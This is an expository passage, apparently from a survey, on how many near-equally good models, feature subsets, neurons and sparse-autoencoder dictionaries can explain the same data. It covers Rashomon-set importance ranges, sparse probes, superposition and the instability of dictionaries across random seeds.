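Fisher and colleagues prove that reliance reflects a causal effect under strong conditions. If a treatment is as good as randomly assigned among people with the same background features, the true prediction rule's reliance on the treatment depends on the treatment's effect. Suppose half the patients receive a treatment that raises the outcome by 2 units for everyone, and the remaining variance in the outcome is 4. Scrambling the treatment raises the squared error from 4 to 6, so the reliance is 6/4 = 1.5. The condition fails if an unmeasured variable influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome.

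An unmeasured variable can also hide a feature's importance. Suppose a lender records two independent yes-or-no facts about applicants, A and B, each true of half of them. Half of the applicants, regardless of A and B, have a second job that the lender doesn't know about. Applicants without a second job default exactly when A is true, and the rest default exactly when B is true. A rule that used A, B and whether the applicant has a second job would never be wrong, and scrambling A would raise its error rate to 25%. Without the information about second jobs, "predict default when A is true" and "predict default when B is true" both have a 25% error rate, and no rule does better. A lender that fitted the rule with B would conclude that A is irrelevant.

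Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, use the Rashomon set to guard against this. They imagine fixing the unmeasured variable at each of its possible values, which turns the true rule into several partial rules that use only recorded features (in the example, the rule with A and the rule with B). If the analyst can name a ceiling on the loss of every partial rule, here 25%, then the set of models at or below that ceiling contains them all. Across that set, scrambling A raises the error rate by 0 to 25 percentage points, a range that includes the true figure of 25.

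With a finite sample, the measured loss of a partial rule might be above the ceiling by chance, so the method raises the ceiling by

√( r²·ln(C/δ) / (2n) ).

Here r is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, C is an upper limit on the number of models in the set, δ is the accepted chance of missing one, and n is the number of cases. If the loss is the error rate, C is one million and δ is 5%, the ceiling rises by 9.2 percentage points with 1,000 cases and by 0.9 with 100,000. A further adjustment accounts for the penalty on complex models.

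On FICO's credit data, the share of accounts with a balance seemed important when it was the only recorded feature. As the researchers added other features, the range of its importance came to include zero. An external risk estimate remained important throughout. The method's weak point is the ceiling, which is an assumption about what is missing that the recorded data cannot confirm.

### Reporting the models themselves

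An analyst could also publish the good models themselves instead of importance scores. In *Large numbers of explanatory variables, a semi-descriptive analysis*, Cox and Battey (2017) objected that the lasso returns one sparse model when others may fit virtually as well, and suggested reporting all the small models that fit adequately. Researchers could then use knowledge of the subject or new data to choose between them.

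With thousands of features there are too many small models to test, so the procedure begins by screening the features. Suppose there are 1,000. The analyst arranges them in a 10 × 10 × 10 cube and fits a regression to the ten features on each line of the cube, which makes 300 regressions. Each feature appears in three of them, alongside a total of 27 other features. The analyst keeps the features that do well in, say, at least two of their three regressions, and repeats the process until perhaps 20 remain. Twenty features have 21,699 subsets of one to five features. The analyst tests each subset against the model with all 20 features and reports every subset the test does not reject.

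The resulting list is a confidence set of models. If a small true model exists and its features pass the screening, a test that wrongly rejects a true model 5% of the time should keep it on the list 95% of the time. This gives the cut-off a statistical meaning that a tolerance of 5% or 10% lacks, though using the same data for screening and testing makes the guarantee less exact. The list also shows which features occur together, whether a feature appears in every model, and which features replace it when it is absent.

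The screening is the risky step because a feature dropped there cannot appear in any reported model. In *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models*, Lewis and Battey (2023) worked out which models are likely to stay in the confidence set, identified patterns among the features that can make the screening less effective, and suggested improvements.

### Does the answer depend on the class and the tolerance?

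A claim about "all good models" covers only the good models of one class, and the choice of class can reverse the conclusion. In Dong and Rudin's recidivism data, gender was the least important of the four plotted features for logistic regressions, but it was more important than age for decision trees. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) also finds that importance varies across model classes, and questions interpreting data through only one class.

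When a model class fits the data badly, its importance intervals can be narrow and still miss the true value. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes with an increasingly curved relation to the features and analysed them with linear models. At moderate curvature, their intervals still covered the true reliance, while those from a standard bootstrap began to miss it, but theirs were typically two to four times as wide. At stronger curvature, both methods failed. Larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

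The best reply is to state the model class and the loss tolerance as part of the claim, and to vary both. If a good model ignores a feature, it remains a counterexample to the claim that every good model needs that feature, even in a larger class, provided the limit on the loss stays the same. But if every good model in one class needs the feature, a larger class may still contain a good model that doesn't.

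The limit depends on the benchmark. *Can we Agree?* (2023) warns that a very low tolerance could leave the Rashomon set empty. This can happen only if the benchmark comes from outside the model class. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) compared several kinds of model, using the lowest loss that any of them achieved as the benchmark. With a tolerance of 1%, the cloud method found no good logistic regressions on two data sets, one of them FICO's.

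### What can a sample of good models establish?

Researchers can list every good model for sparse trees and some linear models, but for most other classes they can only sample. A sample may miss the models that give a variable its highest or lowest importance. When Li and colleagues compared samplers on the COMPAS data, two methods for neural networks found only part of the range of importance for sex and age.

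Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, present a sampler meant to cover the range with few models. It accepts any trained model as a starting point. The 2024 version of the work describes how it proceeds:

1. It leaves the reference model unchanged and alters the inputs instead. For example, multiplying one feature by 0.9 before it enters the model creates a slightly different model.
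2. It pushes one feature at a time further from its original values, and records each altered model, until the loss reaches the tolerance.
3. It measures how much each recorded model relies on each feature.

Li and colleagues score a sampler by adding up the gaps between the highest and lowest importance it finds for each feature. In 2024, the complete enumeration of sparse trees had the widest total range for single features, and their sampler came second. The 2026 paper reports a comparable or wider range with up to about 100 times fewer models than the enumeration.

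However, the sampler can miss some kinds of good model even when the total range is wide. Suppose the reference model is f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1. Altering x2 doesn't change the output of f, so every model the sampler records will have no reliance on x2. It will never find g = x2, which is just as accurate. This is a serious limitation for sparse classifiers, since they ignore most features by design. Starting from several reference models that use different sets of features would help.

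Finding one good model that ignores a feature refutes the claim that every good model needs it. If a sample contains no such model, the claim is still unproven, because the sampler may have missed one. Establishing necessity requires a complete enumeration of the good models or a proven bound like those that Fisher and colleagues calculate.

### A claim about all good models and the model in use

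Someone affected by a decision may object that a statement about thousands of models describes no model in use. This can be true of averages, just as an averaged gene panel need not match any of the models behind it. The 78.4% for LINC00486 describes a collection of trees, each of which either uses the gene or does not. The ends of two ranges may also belong to different models. In the example with the copies, no model with β between 0 and 1 has a reliance of 5 on both.

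If the deployed model belongs to the Rashomon set, its reliance on a feature falls within the range, but the range may be too wide to be informative about that model. In Fisher and colleagues' study, good models' reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and the reference model's was 1.09. For anyone who can run the deployed model, it is better to measure its reliance directly. The range is useful when the model is secret, as COMPAS is, or when nobody has chosen one yet. Before choosing a model, a lender that wants to avoid a feature can use the range to learn whether any good model does without it.

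## Do many subsets of a network's neurons also work equally well?

The classifiers discussed so far take their features from external data, such as gene activities, loan records or temperature readings. A neural network computes thousands of numbers between its input and its output, and researchers can use these as features for a second classifier. As before, many small sets of features may predict about equally well.

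A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from these activations, such as whether a text is in French. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio as an early influential example of probing. They trained linear probes separately from the network to measure how well each layer's activations reveal information relevant to the task.

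A sparse probe is limited to k neurons, so it is a sparse classifier whose features are activations. A layer of 2,048 neurons has more than 10^100 subsets of 50 neurons.

### Random neurons from one layer

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) proposed that many large enough random subsets of a layer's neurons perform about as well as the whole layer. Dalvi and colleagues (2020) had found that small sets of neurons were enough for many language tasks, but they selected the neurons carefully from all of a network's layers. Nanda and colleagues chose theirs at random from one layer, usually the last before the output.

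They tested 30 image networks. For each subset, they trained a new linear probe on a task that the network had not been trained for, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on the full layer. If the layer has n neurons, and k is the smallest number for which random subsets reach on average at least a share δ of the full layer's accuracy, the diffused redundancy is

DR = 1 − k/n.

This measure is the share of neurons that an analyst can discard at random. Nanda and colleagues estimated it from five random subsets of neurons at each of several sizes. The table gives the share the analyst has to keep when δ is 90%, for four networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection.

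| Network | Neurons in the layer | Everyday objects and animals (10 classes) | Everyday objects and animals (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pet breeds (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

A δ of 90% is a generous tolerance. If the full layer classifies 90% of images correctly, a subset qualifies with 81%, even though it makes almost twice as many errors. On the ten-class task, ResNet50 came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy with 20% of its neurons.

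The share of neurons a network needs depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 needs 10% of its neurons to tell pet breeds apart but 80% for flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. The share also depends on the width of the layer. On the ten-class task, all four networks need between about 100 and 205 neurons, which is a larger share of a narrow layer than of a wide one. When Nanda and colleagues tested a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its last layer, nearly all of them were necessary.

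Redundancy also depends on how a network is trained. It was higher in networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet and in networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made almost no difference. This is surprising because dropout should encourage a network to spread the same information over many neurons.

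The subsets work because they carry much of the same information. In the ResNet50 trained to resist misleading changes, two random tenths of the layer share only about 20 of their 205 neurons. Yet they scored about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how similarly their activations arrange the same images. The ordinary ResNet50 needed subsets twice as large to reach a similar score. In both networks, a large enough random subset also predicted about as well as the same number of principal components, the mixtures of neurons that capture the most variation. The layer therefore resembles the disease example, in which thousands of genes were noisy readings of one process, except that a layer probably reflects many processes.

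Subsets with nearly the same average accuracy can still differ from the full layer on certain kinds of images. As Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, the extra errors fell mostly on a few classes.

### Keeping eight dimensions out of thousands

Similar results hold for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent whole texts. Each number is called a dimension. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first dimensions of each embedding. They also tried keeping random dimensions and found the same trends.

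Two large models, one with 3,584 dimensions and the other with 4,096, classified almost as well with only eight dimensions. One of these models, gte-Qwen2, scored 76.3 with two dimensions, while an older model scored 75.7 with all 1,024. Scores for retrieval (finding the documents that match a query) fell steadily as dimensions were removed, though gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points with 512 left.

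Part of the explanation is that these models receive an instruction describing the task along with each text, and the instruction changes the embedding. Tsukagoshi and Sasano gave gte-Qwen2 the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and estimated how many dimensions would capture the essential structure of the embeddings. They estimated 22 for classification instructions and between 32 and 36 for retrieval. A model instructed to classify whether a review is positive has probably done most of the classification before the probe receives the embedding, and the answer can then appear in almost any dimension.

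In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) went further by also storing each remaining number with fewer bits. They either truncated the embeddings or projected them onto principal components. A projection mixes all the original dimensions, so its success does not show that a small subset of them is enough. The table gives the best scores they observed for gte-Qwen2, as percentages of its original score.

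| Storage limit, as a share of the original | Classification, truncated | Classification, projected | Retrieval, truncated | Retrieval, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 93.2 | 99.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 97.8 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 52.1 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 |

The embeddings in the first row have eight bits each, down from 114,688. Eight bits allow only 256 different embeddings, so in a collection of thousands of documents, many must share an embedding, and retrieval fails because it can't tell them apart. But a classifier with two possible answers only needs to sort the 256 embeddings into two groups. The percentages also make classification look better by comparison, because random guessing on a yes-or-no question retains more than half of a 90% score, while randomly guessing which document matches a query retains almost none of the retrieval score.

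### Does a tie mean that the dimensions are copies?

Random removal harms retrieval less when it removes a smaller share of the dimensions. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed a random half of the dimensions from six models' embeddings, drawing ten random halves for each model. On average, the models kept 95% to 98% of their classification scores and 87% to nearly 100% of their retrieval scores.

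They doubt that duplication among the dimensions explains this. As they trained a model, the correlations between its dimensions weakened, but truncation did no more damage than before. They propose instead that many dimensions are harmful, so random removal discards bad ones along with good ones. When they removed one model's 1,024 dimensions one at a time, 430 of the removals raised the average classification score. But each removal changed the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so many dimensions would look harmful by chance.

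Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Retrieval compares two texts by multiplying their embeddings dimension by dimension and adding up the products. A random half of several hundred products gives a good estimate of the total, just as a poll of half a town does for its vote. Many subsets can therefore work about equally well even if no neuron is a copy of another.

Special training doesn't explain this either. Developers train some embedding models so that their first dimensions work on their own. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of models that were identical except that only one in each pair had this training. After truncation, the ordinary models usually did better than the specially trained ones until about 80% of the dimensions had been removed.

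### Two selected dimensions of BERT

In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) reduced the support to two or three dimensions, but they selected the dimensions by performance rather than blindly. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that represents a text with 768 activations, and first fine-tuned it (continued its training) on one task at a time. Then they tried thousands of random pairs of dimensions, ranked them on validation cases, and measured the best on separate test cases.

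When judging whether film reviews were positive, the five best pairs of dimensions were right on 94.2% to 94.8% of test cases, compared with 94.8% for all 768 dimensions. The best pairs also came close to the full set on most other tasks. The clearest exception was MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The best pair got 75.1%, the best three dimensions 78.8%, and the full set 83.2%. MNLI is the only one of the eight tasks with three possible answers, which may be why two dimensions were not enough.

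Most pairs of dimensions do not work as well as the best ones. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, Fukuhata and Kano singled out five dimensions as especially effective and tested all ten pairs of them. These pairs had test accuracies from 44.0% to 73.2%, while the best pair from the wider search reached 87.9%. However, they kept the output weights that BERT had learned with all 768 dimensions, so a pair that did badly might do well with a newly trained probe.

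Fine-tuning also affects what can be found in the network. When Fukuhata and Kano froze BERT's own layers and trained only new layers on top, accuracy on the film reviews fell from 94.8% to 78.4%. So the finding is more about a network that has just learned to give one answer than about how BERT represents language in general.

### Sparse probes that name neurons

Random subsets show that information is widespread, but researchers often want to know which particular neurons carry it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained sparse probes for over 100 properties in seven language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The properties included the language of a text, parts of speech, and the occupations of people it names. The method has three steps:

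1. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activation with and without the property, and shortlist the neurons with the largest differences.
2. Choose k neurons from the shortlist. One way is to train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer neurons each time. For small k, an exact search can find the best set and prove that it is the best, though only among the shortlisted neurons.
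3. Train a final probe on the chosen neurons and test it on new text.

With k = 1, the method found neurons that were active almost only in French text or in a particular programming language. Other properties needed several neurons. For example, three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else Gurnee and colleagues checked.

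However, a single-neuron probe can have dozens of close alternatives. For 21 two-word phrases like this one, one to five neurons usually stood out, but even the 50th-best neuron in a layer was a good predictor by itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that duplicate the chosen ones, much as the lasso keeps one gene from a correlated group. They recommend removing the chosen neurons and searching again.

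Some properties had no good sparse probe. For telling true statements from false ones, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe was detecting how unexpected a statement was rather than whether it was false. What to probe remains unsettled even with newer methods that learn a dictionary of internal features. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 evaluation, these methods did not consistently beat simple linear probes.

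### Did the network learn it, or did the probe?

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so its success may reflect the probe more than the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the probe to predict it. The labels are unrelated to anything in the language, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Testing on held-out text does not reveal this memorisation, because the same words appear there. If a probe does as well on random labels as on real parts of speech, its score on parts of speech is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

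A linear probe on a whole layer can memorise many labels. By Cover's limit of two random patterns per weight, a probe with 2,048 weights can fit random labels for about 4,096 cases, while one with 50 weights can fit about 100. Sparse probes have the advantage of being less able to memorise, although searching for the best 50 neurons restores some of that capacity.

Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The copy's activations can still contain everything in the input. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, where x is the input and W is a random square matrix. W almost always has an inverse, so x = W⁻¹h. If a linear rule v·x detects a property in the input, then v·(W⁻¹h) detects it equally well in the activations. A probe that scores 90% on the trained network and 88% on the random one is therefore mostly using information that was already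 in the input.

In a milder control, Gurnee and colleagues kept the trained network but multiplied its activations for the two-word phrases by a random matrix, so that each new number was a mixture of all the neurons in a layer. The 50 best neurons predicted better than the 50 best mixtures. This is evidence that individual neurons carry meaningful information, since arbitrary mixtures would otherwise have done just as well, but it doesn't show that later layers use the information.

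### Information that nothing uses

Suppose the fever monitor were a small network with two neurons. The first has the activation h1 = x1, the reading of the first thermometer, and the second has h2 = x2. The output is

f = 1·h1 + 0·h2.

The two thermometers always agree, so a probe can detect a fever perfectly from either neuron. But the second neuron, h2, has an outgoing weight of zero, so changing it cannot affect the alarm. The probe therefore has two equally good supports, {h1} and {h2}, even though the network uses only h1.

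The experiments on random subsets have the same limit, because Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for every subset, whereas a network's own later layers have fixed weights and cannot adapt when neurons are removed. Takeshita and colleagues (2025) also tested models without retraining. They removed either the first or the last half of the final activations in two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and let the models generate answers with the rest. On school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 1%, and Qwen's from 76.6% to less than 5%. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen lost only about one percentage point and Llama about ten.

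A third test, on questions about short passages, is weak evidence that the truncated versions work, even though both models kept over 96% of their scores. All four truncated versions scored exactly 50.07%, which is also the share of the test questions that have no answer, so a model that never answered anything would get the same score.

Researchers have found readable but unused information in trained networks too. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small networks that process sequences of nested brackets. From the activations, probes could read the nesting depth, a distance between brackets, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the information about depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the network's access to the bracket that had to close next ruined it. These were different kinds of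 intervention, so their effect sizes are not strictly comparable, but the near-zero effect of the first is still evidence that the networks made little use of depth and distance.

A probe may easily read a property from a layer even when that property accounts for very little of the layer's activity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reversed the usual procedure and predicted the activations from the properties. In a speech network tuned to identify speakers, probes could still recognise speech sounds in the top layers, but information about those sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the activations.

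Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty with neurons that seemed to encode facts about people, such as gender or occupation. Ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected the model's answers to questions about those facts. They suggest that an earlier layer may have already worked out the fact, with these neurons only responding to it, or that other neurons may have been able to take over. The probe's accuracy would be the same in both cases. By contrast, setting their French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, ablating a single such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

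A network can also use information that a linear probe reads badly. If two neurons held the two yes-or-no features from the toy data of Marx and colleagues, a later layer could compute whether exactly one feature was yes, but a linear probe could not exceed 75% accuracy. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image by dividing it into patches and processing each patch through many layers. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the patches containing objects, but those activations had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, activations for the same patches influenced the answer, but probes could read the count from them only weakly.

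## What changes when features must be found rather than given?

A gene classifier chooses its support from a fixed list of features, the measured activities of named genes, which the laboratory drew up before anyone fitted a model. Anyone who explains a neural network must first decide what the candidate features are. A sparse probe uses neurons as the candidates and selects among them just as a gene classifier selects among genes. But a network may represent an internal feature, such as whether a text is in French, as a pattern over many neurons, and one neuron may belong to many patterns. In that case, choosing a subset of neurons differs from choosing a subset of internal features.

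### Three internal features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and represents three internal features with them. Each internal feature has a direction, which is the pair of activations that appears when only that feature is active, at strength 1:

u1 = (1, 0), u2 = (−1/2, √3/2), u3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The directions lie at 120 degrees to one another. A later layer can measure the strength of an internal feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products. When only the first feature is active, the result for that feature is 1·1 + 0·0 = 1, and the result for the second is 1·(−1/2) + 0·(√3/2) = −1/2. This −1/2 is the overlap between the two directions, which is the same for every pair. A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero would remove the false results and keep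 the correct one.

This is superposition, and it works as long as the internal features are rarely active together. If the first and second are both active at strength 1, their patterns add up to (1/2, √3/2), which gives readings of 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The right pair can still be identified, but at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

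The table shows what happens to the three readings when someone silences a neuron by setting its activation to zero.

| Active internal feature | Activations | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | Neuron 1 silenced | Neuron 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| 2 | (−1/2, √3/2) | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 3/4, −3/4 | −1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 3 | (−1/2, −√3/2) | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 0, −3/4, 3/4 | −1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

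Silencing the first neuron erases the first internal feature and lowers the correct readings for the other two from 1 to 3/4. Silencing the second neuron leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two impossible to tell apart. To remove only the second feature, an analyst would have to know its direction and subtract its contribution from both neurons. By contrast, deleting a column of gene data removes that gene's measurement and leaves the others unchanged.

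### A rotation can make a sparse description dense

Individual neurons may not correspond to a network's internal features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Suppose 100 neurons each represent one feature, and only one neuron is active, at strength 1. Rotating the activations can spread this evenly, giving all 100 neurons an activation of 0.1. If the next step only multiplies the activations by weights, changing those weights can undo the rotation, so the network produces the same output with 100 active neurons as it did with one.

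An analyst could mix gene measurements in the same way, turning 20,000 genes into 20,000 weighted sums. But there would still be a reason to prefer the original columns, because a laboratory can measure or block a single gene.

A network's neurons also form a special set of coordinates if each neuron applies its own function to its total. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero turns the totals (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the totals by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which has no negative numbers to replace, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation now changes the result. Researchers call a set of coordinates that is special because of the network's arithmetic a privileged basis.

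Language models contain both kinds of coordinates. Each layer has a block that computes thousands of neuron activations and then combines them, through further weights, into a shorter list of outputs. Only the neurons are a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that would let Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects. They needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as neurons. Earlier studies comparing neurons with other units had often used the outputs as the baseline, which made neurons look worse than they are.

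### Learning a dictionary

If neurons mix internal features, researchers can try to learn the right directions from the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. From a layer's activations h, an encoder calculates a strength for each item in a dictionary, and a decoder then rebuilds the activations from the items:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

Here z holds the strengths, σ sets most of them to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one item. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ. To keep z sparse, some versions add a penalty on the total strength, while the TopK version keeps only the k largest strengths. In the two-neuron example, a dictionary of u1, u2 and u3 would rebuild each pattern in the table with a single item.

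The autoencoder therefore gives every activation a small support, but it also learns the dictionary from which that support is drawn. Whether the data determine a single dictionary depends on how the internal features occur. A rival dictionary with the opposite directions, −u1, −u2 and −u3, can rebuild u1 only by adding −u2 and −u3, so it needs two items where the first dictionary needs one. If the three internal features usually occur one at a time, sparsity favours the first dictionary.

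Suppose instead that the two neurons represent the time of day as a position on a circle, with every hour equally common, so that no direction is special. The rival dictionary is the first one rotated by 60 degrees, and no item in one points the same way as any item in the other. Both dictionaries can rebuild every hour exactly from at most two items, and they are equally sparse on average. The activations therefore give no basis for choosing between them.

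### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much this happens in practice. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Then they paired the items of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, which for directions of length 1 is the overlap described earlier. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both produced it, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

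Two dictionaries of about 33,000 items each, trained for the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their items. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 items each shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with dictionary size.

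Some of the unshared items were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the network's activations distinguish such citations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often dictionary items reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 16,384 items, on one layer of GPT-2, and looked for every item of one dictionary in the other 95. On average, an item reappeared in about 75% of them. They called an item stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several types of autoencoder,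 including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each item.

| Type | Items active at once | Variation explained | Stable items | Unstable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

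The penalty version is much more stable than TopK at similar accuracy, but it uses almost three times as many items at once. JumpReLU matches the most accurate TopK version with a third as many unstable items. So the amount of multiplicity depends partly on the method, as the stability of a gene list does. More data did not remove the multiplicity in the main TopK setting, where the share of unstable items fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion word-pieces.

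The unstable items also matter less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable items, and removing the unstable ones did far less damage to both, even though they took four times as many to make up for unstable items being active less often. The automatic descriptions of unstable items mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable items.

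The unstable items were more reproducible as a group than individually. The space they spanned in one run closely matched the space they spanned in another. The circle example would produce the same result, since each dictionary would divide the same plane differently. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them crowded into a single plane. The other 80 were recovered in nearly every run, while those in the plane were recovered about a quarter of the time. The test shows that crowding can cause instability, though they acknowledge that crowding need not explain every unstable item in a real model.

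A dictionary item can fail to reappear across runs even when every run captures the region it belongs to. A low reappearance rate is therefore as ambiguous as a low selection frequency for a gene.

### Interpretable items from random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its items make sense. Usually a language model reads passages in which an item is active and describes the item. A model then uses that description to predict where the item is active in other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, items from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. As a control, they ran the trained models with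 a new random code for every word each time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network can produce sensible items because its activations still depend on the text. If a word always enters the network with the same code, random weights turn it into a consistent pattern, and an autoencoder can learn an item for that pattern. "Active on the word *lion*" is an accurate description of that item, even though the network learned nothing about lions. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data with three internal features in two dimensions through a small random network, and the outputs still clustered along separate arms.

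Although the scores did not reflect it, items from later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They do not claim that dictionaries from trained models contain nothing more than those from random models.

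Reproducibility distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable items fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly. Stability is evidence that an item reflects some structure in the activations, but a stable item could still represent information that later layers don't use.

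### Testing items against artificial copies

An analyst who has a dictionary may want to know which items relate to a particular property. With tens of thousands of items, some will match any set of labels by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a statistical method for this problem called knockoffs. The method has four steps:

1. For each item, generate an artificial copy, the knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other items but carries no further information about the label.
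2. Fit a sparse logistic regression that can use both the items and their knockoffs.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of the original item's weight. For an irrelevant item, this difference W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Choose the lowest threshold t at which (1 + the number of items with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most a target q, and keep the items with W ≥ t.

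The fourth step works because irrelevant items should fall below −t about as often as they rise above t, so the number below −t estimates how many of the items above t are false positives. Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active of 32,768 items from one layer of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 film review snippets labeled by whether they were positive. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 items passed. Since (1 + n)/129 can be at most 0.1, no more than 11 items had a W of −0.158 or lower.

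Enkhbayar infers that about a quarter of the items carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest does not follow, because knockoffs limit only the average share of false discoveries among the selected items, and an item that misses the threshold may still be informative. The method also tests whether an item adds anything once the other 511 are known. If two items are copies of each other, neither adds anything, so both could count as noise even if they are the best predictors of sentiment in the dictionary.

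The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but feature activations in a sparse autoencoder include many exact zeros. The experiment also used only one dictionary. Another seed would probably have changed some of the 512 candidates, and no test on one dictionary can correct for that.

### Making dictionaries agree

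The most direct remedy for seed dependence is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the items from several dictionaries, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable items and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Because this method requires several training runs, the result does not show that a single run could produce a comparable dictionary.

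Other researchers change the training instead. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Fel and colleagues tie the items to typical data points, while Wang and colleagues order the items and require progressively longer portions of the list, each starting with the first item, to reconstruct the activations. Cho and colleagues report more agreement when they train the autoencoder on text the model generated.

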